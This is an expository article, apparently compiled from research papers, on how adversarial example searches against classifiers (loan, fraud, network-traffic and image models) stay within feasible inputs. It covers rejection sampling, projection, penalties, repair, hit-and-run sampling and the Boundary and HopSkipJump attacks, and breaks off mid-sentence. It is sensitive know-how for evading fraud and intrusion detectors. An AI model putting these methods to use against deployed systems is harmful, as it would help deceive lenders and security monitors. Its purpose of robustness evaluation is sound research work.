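# How adversarial example searches stay within feasible inputs: rejection, projection and their costs

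## The search problem and five ways to keep it feasible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. Researchers look for such inputs because a model's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to its behaviour when somebody is trying to mislead it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies the input but not the trained model, and must keep the modified input similar to the original, for instance under some measure of distance.

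An adversarial example must be feasible as well as similar to the original. Unlike a slightly altered photograph, which is still a photograph, a slightly altered row in a lender's database may describe a borrower who cannot exist, such as one with more open accounts than total accounts. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) makes this point more generally. In many domains the model is part of a larger system that takes in real objects, such as loan requests or network traffic, and an altered row may not correspond to any such object. A robustness test that counts these rows as successes includes attacks that could not happen, and a test that handles the feasibility limits poorly can also miss real threats.

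### The feasible set

Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label, and $L(x', y)$ the model's loss on a changed input $x'$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The search problem is

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad x' \in F(x), \qquad F(x) = B_\varepsilon(x) \cap R \cap M(x).$$

$B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains every point within distance ε of $x$, where ε is the perturbation budget. $R$ contains every point that satisfies the domain rules, the conditions that all real inputs meet. $M(x)$ contains every point that matches $x$ on the features the attacker cannot change. The mutability mask lists the features the attacker can change. The intersection of these three sets, $F(x)$, is the feasible set.

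The general form, maximising loss over a set of allowed perturbations, comes from robust optimisation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the common framework for attacks and defences. That paper worked with images, and its allowed set was a ball around the original. High loss is a proxy for the real aim, a wrong decision. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) sets out the problem for CaFA, an attack on models of tabular data, with the wrong decision as a separate condition alongside the rules and the cost limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse of the loss problem, which is to require the wrong decision and minimise the distance. This version finds the smallest misleading change for each input, while the loss version gives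 only a pass or fail at one ε.

Three distances recur:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

An invented loan record shows what each part of $F(x)$ excludes. The applicant asks for 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The loan term takes up two columns, one per option, with a 1 in the chosen column and a 0 in the other (a one-hot encoding). Dividing the amount by 40,000, the instalment by 2,000 and the account counts by 50 makes the features comparable. The example uses ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞.

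| Feature | Value | Range the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested (dollars) | 10,000 | 6,000 to 14,000 |
| Monthly instalment (dollars) | 332 | 132 to 532 |
| Open accounts | 9 | 4 to 14 |
| Total accounts | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| 36-month column | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 60-month column | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The rules follow those that *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists for a public dataset of Lending Club loans. Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the term must be a valid category, and the instalment must match the value calculated from the amount, rate and term. The budget excludes a request for 20,000 dollars. The rules exclude 14 open accounts out of a total of 10, and a term of 0.9 in one column and 0.1 in the other, although both are within the budget. The mask excludes a cut in open accounts to 6, which satisfies the budget and the rules, because the figure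 comes from a credit bureau and the applicant cannot change it.

What survives is narrow. The amount can run from 6,000 to 14,000 dollars, the instalment has to follow it from 199 to 465, and everything else stays put: a line segment in a space of six dimensions. (The mask must list the instalment as changeable even though the applicant moves it only by moving the amount. Freeze it, and the equation leaves no feasible point but the original.)

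The example also shows how badly a single distance fits a mixed table. An applicant can choose a 60-month loan, but the switch changes two columns by 1 each, ten times the budget. Simonetto and colleagues use ℓ2 for tables that mix binary, integer and continuous features. Under ℓ2 the switch is a distance of about 1.41, and a budget that large would let the amount range over its whole scale. A small distance also doesn't ensure that the correct answer stays the same. A request for 6,000 dollars may be safer than one for 10,000, in which case a lender who approves it has made no mistake. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, found only six that explicitly considered whether the original meaning survives the change. It also reports a dissent from Kireev and colleagues, who hold that an attacker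 who gets what they want with a feasible input is a threat whether or not the true label has changed.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with gradient access can compute how a small change in each feature affects the loss. This normally requires full knowledge of the model, a setting NIST calls white-box. An attacker with score access can submit an input and get back the model's confidence, while one with decision-only access gets only the label. Each submission is a query, and queries may be slow, limited or easy to notice.

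An attacker who knows everything about a model may still have no gradient to use. Zeng and colleagues point out that XGBoost, a decision-tree model widely used for fraud detection, is not differentiable, so they judge its robustness mainly from attacks that need only queries. An attacker may also know the domain rules perfectly without knowing anything about the model. Checking that 9 is no more than 10, for example, does not require querying the lender's system.

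### Projected gradient descent

For an attacker with gradients, the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It runs as follows.

1. Start at $x$ or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every feature by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Replace the result with the nearest point of $F(x)$.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a set number of iterations, then perhaps restart from another random point.

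As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{F(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

The name speaks of descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Suppose the loss on the loan record rises with every feature and α is 0.02. The step changes the amount to 10,800 dollars, the instalment to 372 dollars, the account counts to 10 and 11, and the term columns to 1.02 and 0.02, a combination that no loan has. Projection under ℓ2 returns the account counts and term columns to their original values and moves the amount and instalment to the nearest pair that satisfies the equation, about 10,924 and 363 dollars.

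Evidence is mixed on how far the result of such a search can be trusted. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no search using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers ℓ∞ balls around small images, and may not carry over to a feasible set restricted by categories and equations, which has a different geometry. Even for images, a search can stop too soon. Liang and colleagues ran the attacks in AutoAttack, a popular evaluation package, well past the default number of iterations on samples of under a hundred images. They found that the default often stops the attacks before they reach their best point, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

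### Five ways to handle the constraints

Rejection sampling requires the least knowledge of $F(x)$ because it needs only a yes-or-no test of feasibility. The search draws candidates at random and keeps those that pass, which are all feasible if the test is complete. For example, suppose the search draws only the two account counts in the loan record, each uniformly from the whole numbers the budget allows. Of the 121 possible pairs, 76 satisfy the rule, an acceptance rate of 63%, or about 1.6 draws per accepted candidate. The rate can fall sharply as the number of features and rules grows. With the instalment equation, it is zero for continuous draws, since a random point almost never lands exactly on a line. Each rejected draw wastes computation, or a model query if the test involves the model's decision.

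Post-hoc filtering applies the same feasibility test only once, after an attack that ignored the constraints. Zeng and colleagues object that this can show how many results are infeasible, but not how well an attacker would do by respecting the constraints from the start. Filtering also misses adversarial examples.

Projection is much more demanding because it requires a way to find the nearest feasible point. It guarantees a feasible result and moves the input no further than necessary. It makes no queries but adds computation at each step, and the amount depends entirely on the shape of the feasible set. For a range limit, projection amounts to clipping each value. Liang and colleagues note that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls inside the valid pixel range also have simple projections, while most other distances have no projection formula. Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness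 of Neural Networks* (2016) that clipping can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it changes the input to the next iteration without updating the optimiser to match.

A penalty turns each rule into a measure of how badly a point breaks it, and subtracts the total from the loss:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \sum_i p_i(x').$$

Simonetto and colleagues show how to convert rules into penalties. The rule $a \le b$ becomes $\max(0, a-b)$, so a record with 14 open accounts out of a total of 10 gets a penalty of 4. The rule $a = b$ becomes $|a-b|$. If two rules must both hold, their penalties are added; if either is enough, the smaller penalty is used. The method needs the rules as formulas, which must be differentiable if the search follows gradients, but it doesn't need a nearest-point solver. Liang and colleagues warn that penalty methods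 may return infeasible solutions. The weight λ is also hard to set. If it is too low, the search accepts broken rules in exchange for higher loss, and if it is too high, the search hardly moves from the original input. Each step takes some extra computation, but the larger drawback is that adversarial examples are lost when the final point breaks a rule.

Repair requires specifying which feature to overwrite and with what value. After the PGD step above, a repair keeps the new amount of 10,800 dollars and recomputes the instalment as 359, whereas projection gave 10,924 and 363. The two operations differ, though authors often use one word for both. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, uses "projecting back" for the repair operator in CAPGD, a variant of PGD for tables that combines repair with penalties. A repair guarantees that the rule it was written for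 holds immediately afterwards, but it can break another rule, move the example outside the budget or undo the model's wrong decision. In the original C-PGD of Simonetto and colleagues, the clip to the budget comes after the repair, so it can break an equation that the repair has just satisfied. Repair usually takes little computation. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that the additional step in constrained versions of several attacks did not add much to the total time.

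Reparameterisation avoids correction altogether by searching over variables whose every value yields a feasible input. Carlini and Wagner's version for images, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes out, sets

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ whatever gives pixel values between 0 and 1, and an optimiser that knows nothing of limits can search over $w$ freely. The guarantee covers only what the formula encodes, here the pixel range and not the budget. For the loan record a single variable is enough: choose an amount $a$ between 6,000 and 14,000 dollars and compute the instalment $i$ from it. There are 8,001 whole-dollar amounts, so an attacker with decision-only access could try them all and settle the question. With gradients, the search follows

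$$\frac{dL}{da} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial i}\,\frac{di}{da},$$

which includes the effect of the instalment. A method that takes the gradient first and repairs the instalment afterwards leaves that effect out, and can step the wrong way.

Building the map requires knowing $F(x)$ well enough to write it down, and the search will never find a feasible input that the map cannot produce. Simonetto and colleagues raise a similar objection to attacks that transform the real object instead of its features. These attacks produce feasible results by construction, but each domain needs its own transformations, and handling the objects takes more computation than handling rows of numbers.

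### Why both conditions need reporting

The rules that define $F(x)$ and the model's decision don't depend on each other. The original loan record is feasible but, if the model is right about it, not adversarial. The record with 14 open accounts out of 10 may well change the decision, but no applicant could submit it.

Feasible success, the share of inputs for which a single candidate meets every condition, has to be counted directly, because it can't be inferred from how often a search changes the decision and how often it satisfies the rules. Simonetto and colleagues tested plain PGD on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. It changed the decision for 100% of the original examples but satisfied the rules for none. When they passed PGD's results to a solver that restored the rules, 100% satisfied the rules but none changed the decision. Feasible success was zero both times. For every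 malware example, their evolutionary search, which maintains a population of candidates for each original, found some candidate that satisfied the rules and some candidate that was misclassified, but a single candidate met both conditions for only 39.3% of the examples.

The choice directly affects robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 100 records correctly and an attack changes 80 of those decisions, but only 10 of the 80 altered records are feasible. Robust accuracy is 20% if every changed decision counts, and 90% if infeasible results count as failed attacks. The 90% figure is correct for that attack, but it is only an upper limit for the model, because a better search might find feasible adversarial examples for some of the other 90 records.

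Some papers report a degree of violation instead of a pass or fail. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports robust accuracy alongside the sum of squared rule violations, and its own method does roughly ten times better than the next best on that sum. This measure is useful for comparing searches, but a lender's validation check has a threshold, and we can't tell from a small average violation how many records would pass it.

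### What published attacks enforce

Of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 address feasibility in some form, eight ignore it and one leaves it to future work. Most of the 44 address it only partly. Structural limits such as value ranges and valid categories appear in 38 studies, mutability in 33 and relations between features in 28, but only 13 of the 53, about a quarter, enforce all three.

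Relations between features are the hard part, and 19 studies enforce them explicitly. The review counts 14 of these as projection-based, probably in a looser sense than nearest-point projection, and cites two that use constraint solvers and three that use penalties. Thirteen studies enforce the relations implicitly, mostly by training a generative model to imitate real data and expecting it to learn them (some studies do both, so the counts add up to more than 28). This approach seems unreliable, since Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test of such models in which up to 99% of the generated samples broke the rules.

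The review covers only papers that introduce a new attack, so it does not show how often people who apply existing attacks to tabular data account for feasibility constraints.

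## Random sampling with rejection: how acceptance falls with dimension

The simplest form of rejection sampling adds random noise to the original input and checks whether the result is feasible. This works well for two or three loosely restricted features, but the acceptance rate α can fall so fast as features are added that the method becomes useless on a table with an ordinary number of columns.

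### Expected draws per accepted point

Suppose the draws are independent and each passes with probability α. Let $N$ be the number of draws up to and including the first that passes. $N$ exceeds $k$ exactly when the first $k$ draws all fail, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. Summing over $k$ gives

$$E[N] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(N > k) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

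The number of draws varies widely around this average. When α is small, about 37% of searches need more than 1/α draws, and about 5% need more than 3/α.

If the search draws uniformly from a region that contains the feasible set, α is the share of the region's volume that the feasible set occupies. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas (2024) prove a more general version in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*. Suppose the target density $p$ is nowhere more than $c$ times the density $q$ that we draw from. If we accept each draw $x$ with probability $p(x)/(c\,q(x))$, the accepted points follow the target distribution exactly, and the acceptance rate is $1/c$. We therefore want a $q$ that is easy to sample and close to $p$, but these aims often conflict.

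### Balls and boxes

Take an ℓ2 budget of ε. The search draws each feature's change independently between −ε and ε, then keeps the draw if its total length is at most ε. The draws fill a cube of side 2ε, and the accepted ones fill the ball inside it. The scale cancels, so set ε to 1 and let $V_d$ be the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. At distance $s$ from the centre in the first two coordinates, the other $d-2$ coordinates fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. Integrating over those two coordinates gives

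$$V_d = V_{d-2}\int_0^1 2\pi s\,(1-s^2)^{(d-2)/2}\,ds = \frac{2\pi}{d}\,V_{d-2}.$$

The same two dimensions multiply the cube's volume by 4, so

$$\alpha_d = \frac{\pi}{2d}\,\alpha_{d-2}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{\pi}{4}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \alpha_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,(d/2)!} \ \text{ for even } d.$$

The factor π/(2d) shrinks as $d$ grows, so the acceptance rate falls faster than exponentially. Going from 98 features to 100 divides the rate by 64.

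When a smaller cube lies inside a larger one, a sample from the larger cube is accepted only if every feature falls within the smaller cube's interval for that feature. If the smaller side is a fraction $q$ of the larger, α is $q^d$.

| Features | Ball in its bounding cube | Cube with 90% of the side | Cube with half the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 35% | 0.098% |
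| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 12% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Sampling the unit ball in 100 dimensions by rejection would take about 10⁵³ years per accepted point at a billion draws a second. Each feature's change is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so its square averages 1/3. The squared length of a draw with 100 features therefore averages about 33, with a standard deviation of about 3, but a point is in the ball only if its squared length is at most 1.

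The cube columns matter more for tabular data, where most limits apply to one feature at a time. With 100 features, cutting a tenth off every range means that each accepted point takes about 38,000 draws. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas make the same argument for any pair of distributions that treat the features independently, where a constant of $c$ for one feature becomes $c^d$ for $d$ features.

### Rules and equations

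Domain rules lower the acceptance rate in a similar way. If half the draws satisfy each of $k$ independent rules, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the draws satisfies all of them, which is one in 1,024 for ten rules and about one in a billion for thirty.

Rules that share features are rarely independent. If three features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are drawn independently from the same range, the rules $a \le b$ and $b \le c$ each hold half the time. Both hold only one time in six, because only one of the six possible orderings satisfies them. If the second rule is $a \le c$ instead, the joint rate rises to one in three, since $a$ only has to be the smallest. In general, the joint rate is the product of each rule's pass rate among the draws that passed the earlier rules, and correlation between the features can raise or lower it.

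When continuous features must satisfy an exact equation, such as the one for the instalment, the acceptance rate is zero because the solutions form a surface with no volume. Real systems usually allow some rounding error, and the acceptance rate then depends on how much they allow.

Suppose the search draws the amount in the previous section's loan record uniformly between 6,000 and 14,000 dollars, and the instalment uniformly between 132 and 532. The correct instalment for any of these amounts lies between 199 and 465 dollars, well inside the range drawn from. If the lender's check tolerates an error of one dollar either way, the accepted instalments form a band 2 dollars wide out of 400, so α is 0.5% whatever the amount. If the check tolerates only one cent, α is one in 20,000. For $m$ separate equations with a small tolerance τ on each, α is roughly proportional to $\tau^m$, so with three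 equations, a tolerance ten times tighter requires about a thousand times as many draws. The evaluator can't loosen τ to save time because it is part of the system under attack.

Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026), in *The Geometric Reasoner*, measured a similar collapse in another field, the search for internal vectors that steer a language model's reasoning. They counted how many random candidates met a fixed limit on the curvature of the path. The acceptance rate was 28.5% on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 9.8% on one with 8 billion and under 1.5% on one with 14 billion, or about 3.5, 10 and more than 66 draws per accepted candidate. They attribute the fall to dimension, which is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways. Their supporting estimate also assumes candidates spread over a whole sphere, while their search draws candidates around the current vector. Their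 own method replaces the filter with penalties.

### Sampling without rejection

The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ describes a poor choice of where to draw from. The ball itself is easy to sample in any dimension:

1. Draw one number per feature from a standard normal distribution.
2. Divide the resulting vector by its length, which gives a uniformly random direction.
3. Multiply it by $\varepsilon\,u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

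The exponent is needed because a ball of radius $r$ has $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. In 100 dimensions, half of uniformly sampled points lie beyond 99.3% of the radius. Sampling from a box is easier still, since each feature can be drawn independently.

Both are what Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas call transformation methods, which use a fixed formula to turn samples that are easy to draw into samples from the target distribution. Such a formula exists for any strictly positive density. It generates the first feature from its own distribution, the second from its distribution given the first, and so on. Computing those conditional distributions can take a lot of computation in high dimensions. The one-variable reparameterisation of the loan record is a trivial case, and it raises the acceptance rate from zero to 100%.

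### Hit-and-run

Many rule sets fall between these extremes. A few dozen linear inequalities $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$, such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", define a polytope, a region with flat faces. The polytope may have no convenient sampling formula and may also fill only a tiny share of any box around it. *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) analyses hit-and-run sampling, which moves around inside such a region without proposing an infeasible point.

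1. Start at a feasible point $x$.
2. Draw a uniformly random direction $\theta$.
3. For each rule, compute $(b_i - a_i \cdot x)/(a_i \cdot \theta)$, the distance $t$ at which the line $x + t\theta$ meets that rule's boundary. The smallest positive distance and the negative one nearest zero mark the ends of the feasible stretch.
4. Draw $t$ uniformly between those ends and move to $x + t\theta$.
5. Repeat from step 2.

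Suppose the two account counts in the loan record, 9 open and 10 total, are continuous and can change. If the walk moves them by $t$ along the direction (0.8, −0.6), the range of open accounts limits $t$ to between −6.25 and 6.25, and the range of total accounts limits it to between −8.33 and 8.33. Open accounts also cannot exceed total accounts, so $t$ can be at most 0.71. The walk therefore draws $t$ between −6.25 and 0.71. A draw of −3, for example, gives 6.6 open accounts out of 11.8. Each step requires one pass over the rules and no model queries.

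The price is that successive points resemble each other. The walk needs a number of steps, its mixing time, before its position is close to a uniform draw. Lörler and Oberdörster (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity*, review the known bounds. For a convex set that contains a ball of radius $r$ and lies inside a ball of radius $R$, the mixing time is at most of the order of

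$$\left(\frac{dR}{r}\right)^2 \log\frac{W}{\delta},$$

where δ is the permitted distance from uniform and $W$ measures how far the starting distribution is from uniform. No bound can improve on the dependence on $d$, $R$ and $r$ for convex sets in general, because a long thin cylinder attains it. If one feature can vary a thousand times as much as another, $(R/r)^2$ contributes a factor of at least a million, though rescaling the features first can remove most of it.

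For isotropic sets, whose spread is the same in every direction, that analysis gave about $d^3$ steps. Chen and Eldan (2022), in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes*, reduced the power of $d$ to about two, but their bound also grew with the eleventh power of $W/\delta$. Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, reduced the dependence on $W/\delta$ to the cube of a logarithm, and Kook and Vempala reduced it to a single logarithm. Their bound still had a factor of $\log d$. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) removes that factor by proving that a flat cut is, up to a constant factor, the narrowest bottleneck a convex set can have. For 100 features, $d^2$ is 10,000. This is not a step count, because the bounds leave their constants unspecified, but the bounds grow as a power of $d$, while the inverse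 acceptance rate of rejection sampling grows exponentially or faster.

A version that changes one feature at a time can take up to $d$ times as many steps, according to Kook and Vempala. It can take far fewer on sets with certain shapes. *A Tale of Two Walks* (2026) gives a bound of about $d \log d$ steps from any starting point on the simplex, the set of non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1. That is roughly the number of steps needed to pick every feature at least once.

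An attacker can always start from the original input, which is feasible but may be a poor starting point. Zhang notes that his bound doesn't cover a walk from a single point. The older bound of Lovász and Vempala does, provided the point is in the interior, but real records often lie on the boundary, with many features at their lower limits, such as counts of zero. With $k$ features at their lower limits, a random line enters the feasible set only if one of its two directions increases all $k$. This has probability $2^{1-k}$, so the expected number of attempts again grows exponentially, here with $k$. Moving the starting point slightly inward first, or changing one feature at a time, avoids this problem.

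Categorical features are harder to handle than linear equations. The walk can move only in directions that preserve the equations, but a one-hot column splits the feasible set into separate pieces, and a random line within one piece never reaches another. The search therefore has to run once for each combination of categories. Non-convexity within a piece is less of a problem. Lörler and Oberdörster point out that Kook and Vempala's method extends to some non-convex sets, and argue informally that bending a long set into a semicircle should not change the order of the mixing time.

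### From feasible to adversarial

A perfect sampler of the feasible set still has to find a point that the model gets wrong. Let β be the share of feasible draws that change the decision. A feasible success then takes 1/(αβ) draws on average and, if the search checks the rules first, 1/β queries. Better sampling removes the factor 1/α and leaves 1/β. (The Boundary Attack uses the model's answer itself as the rejection test, so there every rejection of that kind costs a query.)

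β can also be tiny. Consider a model that adds up 75 features with equal weight $w$ and compares the total with a threshold. Moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by $75w\varepsilon$. Independent uniform noise of the same maximum size changes it by an amount with standard deviation $w\varepsilon\sqrt{75/3} = 5w\varepsilon$, since most of the changes cancel. The directed move is 15 standard deviations out, and random draws will almost never get near it. If the model relies on a single feature, the advantage mostly vanishes.

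*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on actual models. It tested two pretrained models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which classify new rows from a set of labelled ones without further training, and used XGBoost for comparison. The tests used two tables of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 with 75 features and N-BaIoT with 114. Each run gave the model 2,000 labelled rows and held out 1,000 for testing, and each result is a mean over five runs.

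The optimised attack was a 50-step PGD with momentum. It used gradients from a small neural network trained to imitate the target model's probabilities, and the researchers then checked the altered rows on the target itself. Each feature could change by at most ε, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations. For the control, they drew each feature's change independently and uniformly between −ε and ε and clipped it to the same observed ranges. They tested only rows that the model had classified correctly. The gap is the share of these rows that the attack flipped minus the share that noise flipped.

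| Model | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 | Gap on N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | at most 0.380 (ε = 0.20) | at most 0.543 (ε = 0.30) |
| TabICL | 0.351 (ε = 0.05), 0.006 (ε = 0.50) | 0.001 (ε = 0.05), 0.514 (ε = 0.50) |
| XGBoost | at most 0.385 (ε = 0.30) | at most 0.520 (ε = 0.10) |

The direction of the perturbation matters in most of these settings. The exception is TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 at the largest budget, where noise alone flipped nearly as many decisions as the attack. Nassiri and colleagues interpret the attack's high success rate there as general sensitivity to perturbation. Without the noise control, it would have looked like evidence of a strong search. A gap near zero can also mean that both methods fail, so it should be reported with the raw rates. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, these were 64.7% for the attack and 26.1% for noise.

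The comparison probably overstates the optimised attack's advantage somewhat. Both perturbations have the same size limit, but the search effort differs because the control is a single random perturbation rather than the best of many. Uniform noise also moves a feature by only ε/2 on average, while PGD tends to push features to the limit, so a control that moved each feature by exactly ε in a random direction would be stricter. Some rows may flip on almost every draw and others on none, so a noise rate of 26.1% does not mean that about four draws will flip any given row.

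Nassiri and colleagues treated every feature as changeable and enforced no rules between features, and they don't claim that the altered rows correspond to possible traffic. Their noise rates therefore estimate β for a box and leave out α. If the XGBoost case had ten independent rules, each passed half the time, and passing them were unrelated to the model's decision, the share of noise draws that were feasible successes would drop from 26.1% to about one in 3,900. This calculation doesn't apply to the optimised attack, whose survival rate must be measured directly because its changes follow the gradient and may break rules more or less often than noise does.

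## The Boundary Attack: rejection sampling on a model's decisions

Random noise around an input rarely finds an adversarial example, because so little of the neighbourhood is adversarial. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) instead starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, however far it is from the original, and then reduces the distance while keeping the decision wrong. It needs access only to the model's decisions. The search minimises distance without a perturbation budget, and an evaluator compares the final distance with ε afterwards.

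### One step of the attack

Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the current adversarial one and $r$ the ℓ2 distance between them.

1. Find a starting point. If any wrong label will do, draw every pixel uniformly between 0 and 255, and redraw until the model's label differs from the original one. If the attack has a target class, start from a real image of that class.
2. Draw a vector $\eta$ of independent Gaussian noise, rescale it to length $s\,r$, where $s$ is a small fraction, and clip it so that every pixel of $x' + \eta$ stays between 0 and 255.
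3. Project the result onto the sphere of radius $r$ around $x$, which gives a sideways move that leaves the distance unchanged:
$$z = x + r\,\frac{x' + \eta - x}{\lVert x' + \eta - x\rVert}.$$
4. Query the model on $z$. If $z$ is no longer adversarial, discard it and return to step 2.
5. Move a small fraction γ of the way towards the original, to $x + (1-\gamma)(z - x)$, and query again. Keep the new point only if it is still adversarial.
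6. Repeat from step 2 until γ has shrunk almost to zero.

The attack uses projection to enforce the pixel range (step 2) and the distance (step 3), and uses rejection only for the model's decision. The noise usually moves the point slightly away from $x$, so step 3 pulls it back along a straight line towards $x$. Both ends of that line are valid images, so every point on it is within the pixel range. The inward move in step 5 stays within the range for the same reason.

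The sequence above is an approximation. Brendel and colleagues would have preferred to draw each move from the broadest distribution that exactly met the range, step-length and distance conditions, but they found that distribution hard to sample from.

The attack tunes $s$ so that about half the sideways moves pass. If $x'$ lies on the boundary between the two decisions and the boundary is flat nearby, a random sideways move is equally likely to end on either side. If far fewer than half pass, the boundary must curve within the length of a step, so the attack reduces $s$. If about half or more pass, it increases $s$. This finds roughly the longest step over which the boundary is still close to flat. The attack adjusts γ similarly, raising it when most inward moves succeed and lowering it when most fail.

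If the boundary is flat, the search has converged once it reaches the boundary point nearest to the original. The rest of the sphere around the original lies on the original's side of the boundary, so no sideways or inward move from that point can succeed. A real boundary can have several points where no move can succeed. Ten runs on the same image ended at two different minima, at similar distances from the original.

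### Distances and model calls in 2017

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with methods that use gradients. The results below are for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. DeepFool repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, while Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a longer optimisation. The distance is the median, over 250 images, of the squared ℓ2 change divided by the number of pixel values. The number of model calls is an average over 20 images.

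| Attack | Median squared change | Forward passes | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

On some datasets, the Boundary Attack came closer to the original input than Carlini and Wagner's method at its default settings, using only the model's predicted labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack had the smaller median distance, 2.2 × 10⁻³ against 3.6 × 10⁻³.

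The attack took 1.2 million calls to converge, but far fewer to make the change too faint to see. In one targeted example, about 10,000 calls removed any visible trace of the starting image. Running the attack to convergence may also produce changes too small for a stored image to record. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the size of the figures suggests, a squared change of 10⁻⁷ is a typical change of 0.08 grey levels, and an 8-bit image stores only whole levels.

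The attack's value for evaluation is clearest where gradients are misleading. Defensive distillation, a training method once seen as a promising defence, leaves a model with gradients close to zero. A simple one-step gradient attack failed completely on distilled models, but the Boundary Attack still worked. On MNIST, distillation raised the attack's median squared change only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the median rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the distance grew by about half. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness, which seems fair, though the CIFAR-10 model became somewhat harder to attack.

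### What a random direction costs

The attack accepts about half of its sideways moves regardless of the number of features, so the acceptance rate doesn't collapse as it does when sampling a fixed region. But each accepted move makes less progress as the number of features grows.

A step of length 1 in a random direction advances along a fixed direction, such as the one that leads most directly into the adversarial region, by the cosine of the angle between them. In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the step's components add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$ and the typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, the typical cosine is about 0.0026.

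On a flat boundary, the accepted moves are those with a positive cosine, and their cosine averages about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.0021 for this image. Advancing by one step length therefore takes about 490 accepted moves, or roughly 970 sideways queries. An attacker with the gradient could advance that far in one step. The same calculation gives about 70 queries for a 28 by 28 greyscale image, which has 784 features.

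The small cosine also explains why the attack uses projection to control the distance, instead of rejecting moves that end farther from the original. Without the projection, a random move with $s = 0.1$ would end closer only if its cosine with the outward direction were below −0.05, which is 19 standard deviations from the mean. With $s = 0.01$, about one move in 38 would end closer, and most of those would barely reduce the distance.

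Query limits can make this many queries impractical. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's image service at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million calls would take 11 hours. They add that a provider might treat a long run of nearly identical queries as fraud.

### HopSkipJump: learning from rejected draws

When the Boundary Attack rejects a move, it discards the information that the direction was a bad one. Chen and colleagues use both answers to estimate a direction. At a point $x'$ on the boundary, HopSkipJump draws $B$ random unit vectors $u_b$, queries the model a tiny distance $h$ along each, and computes

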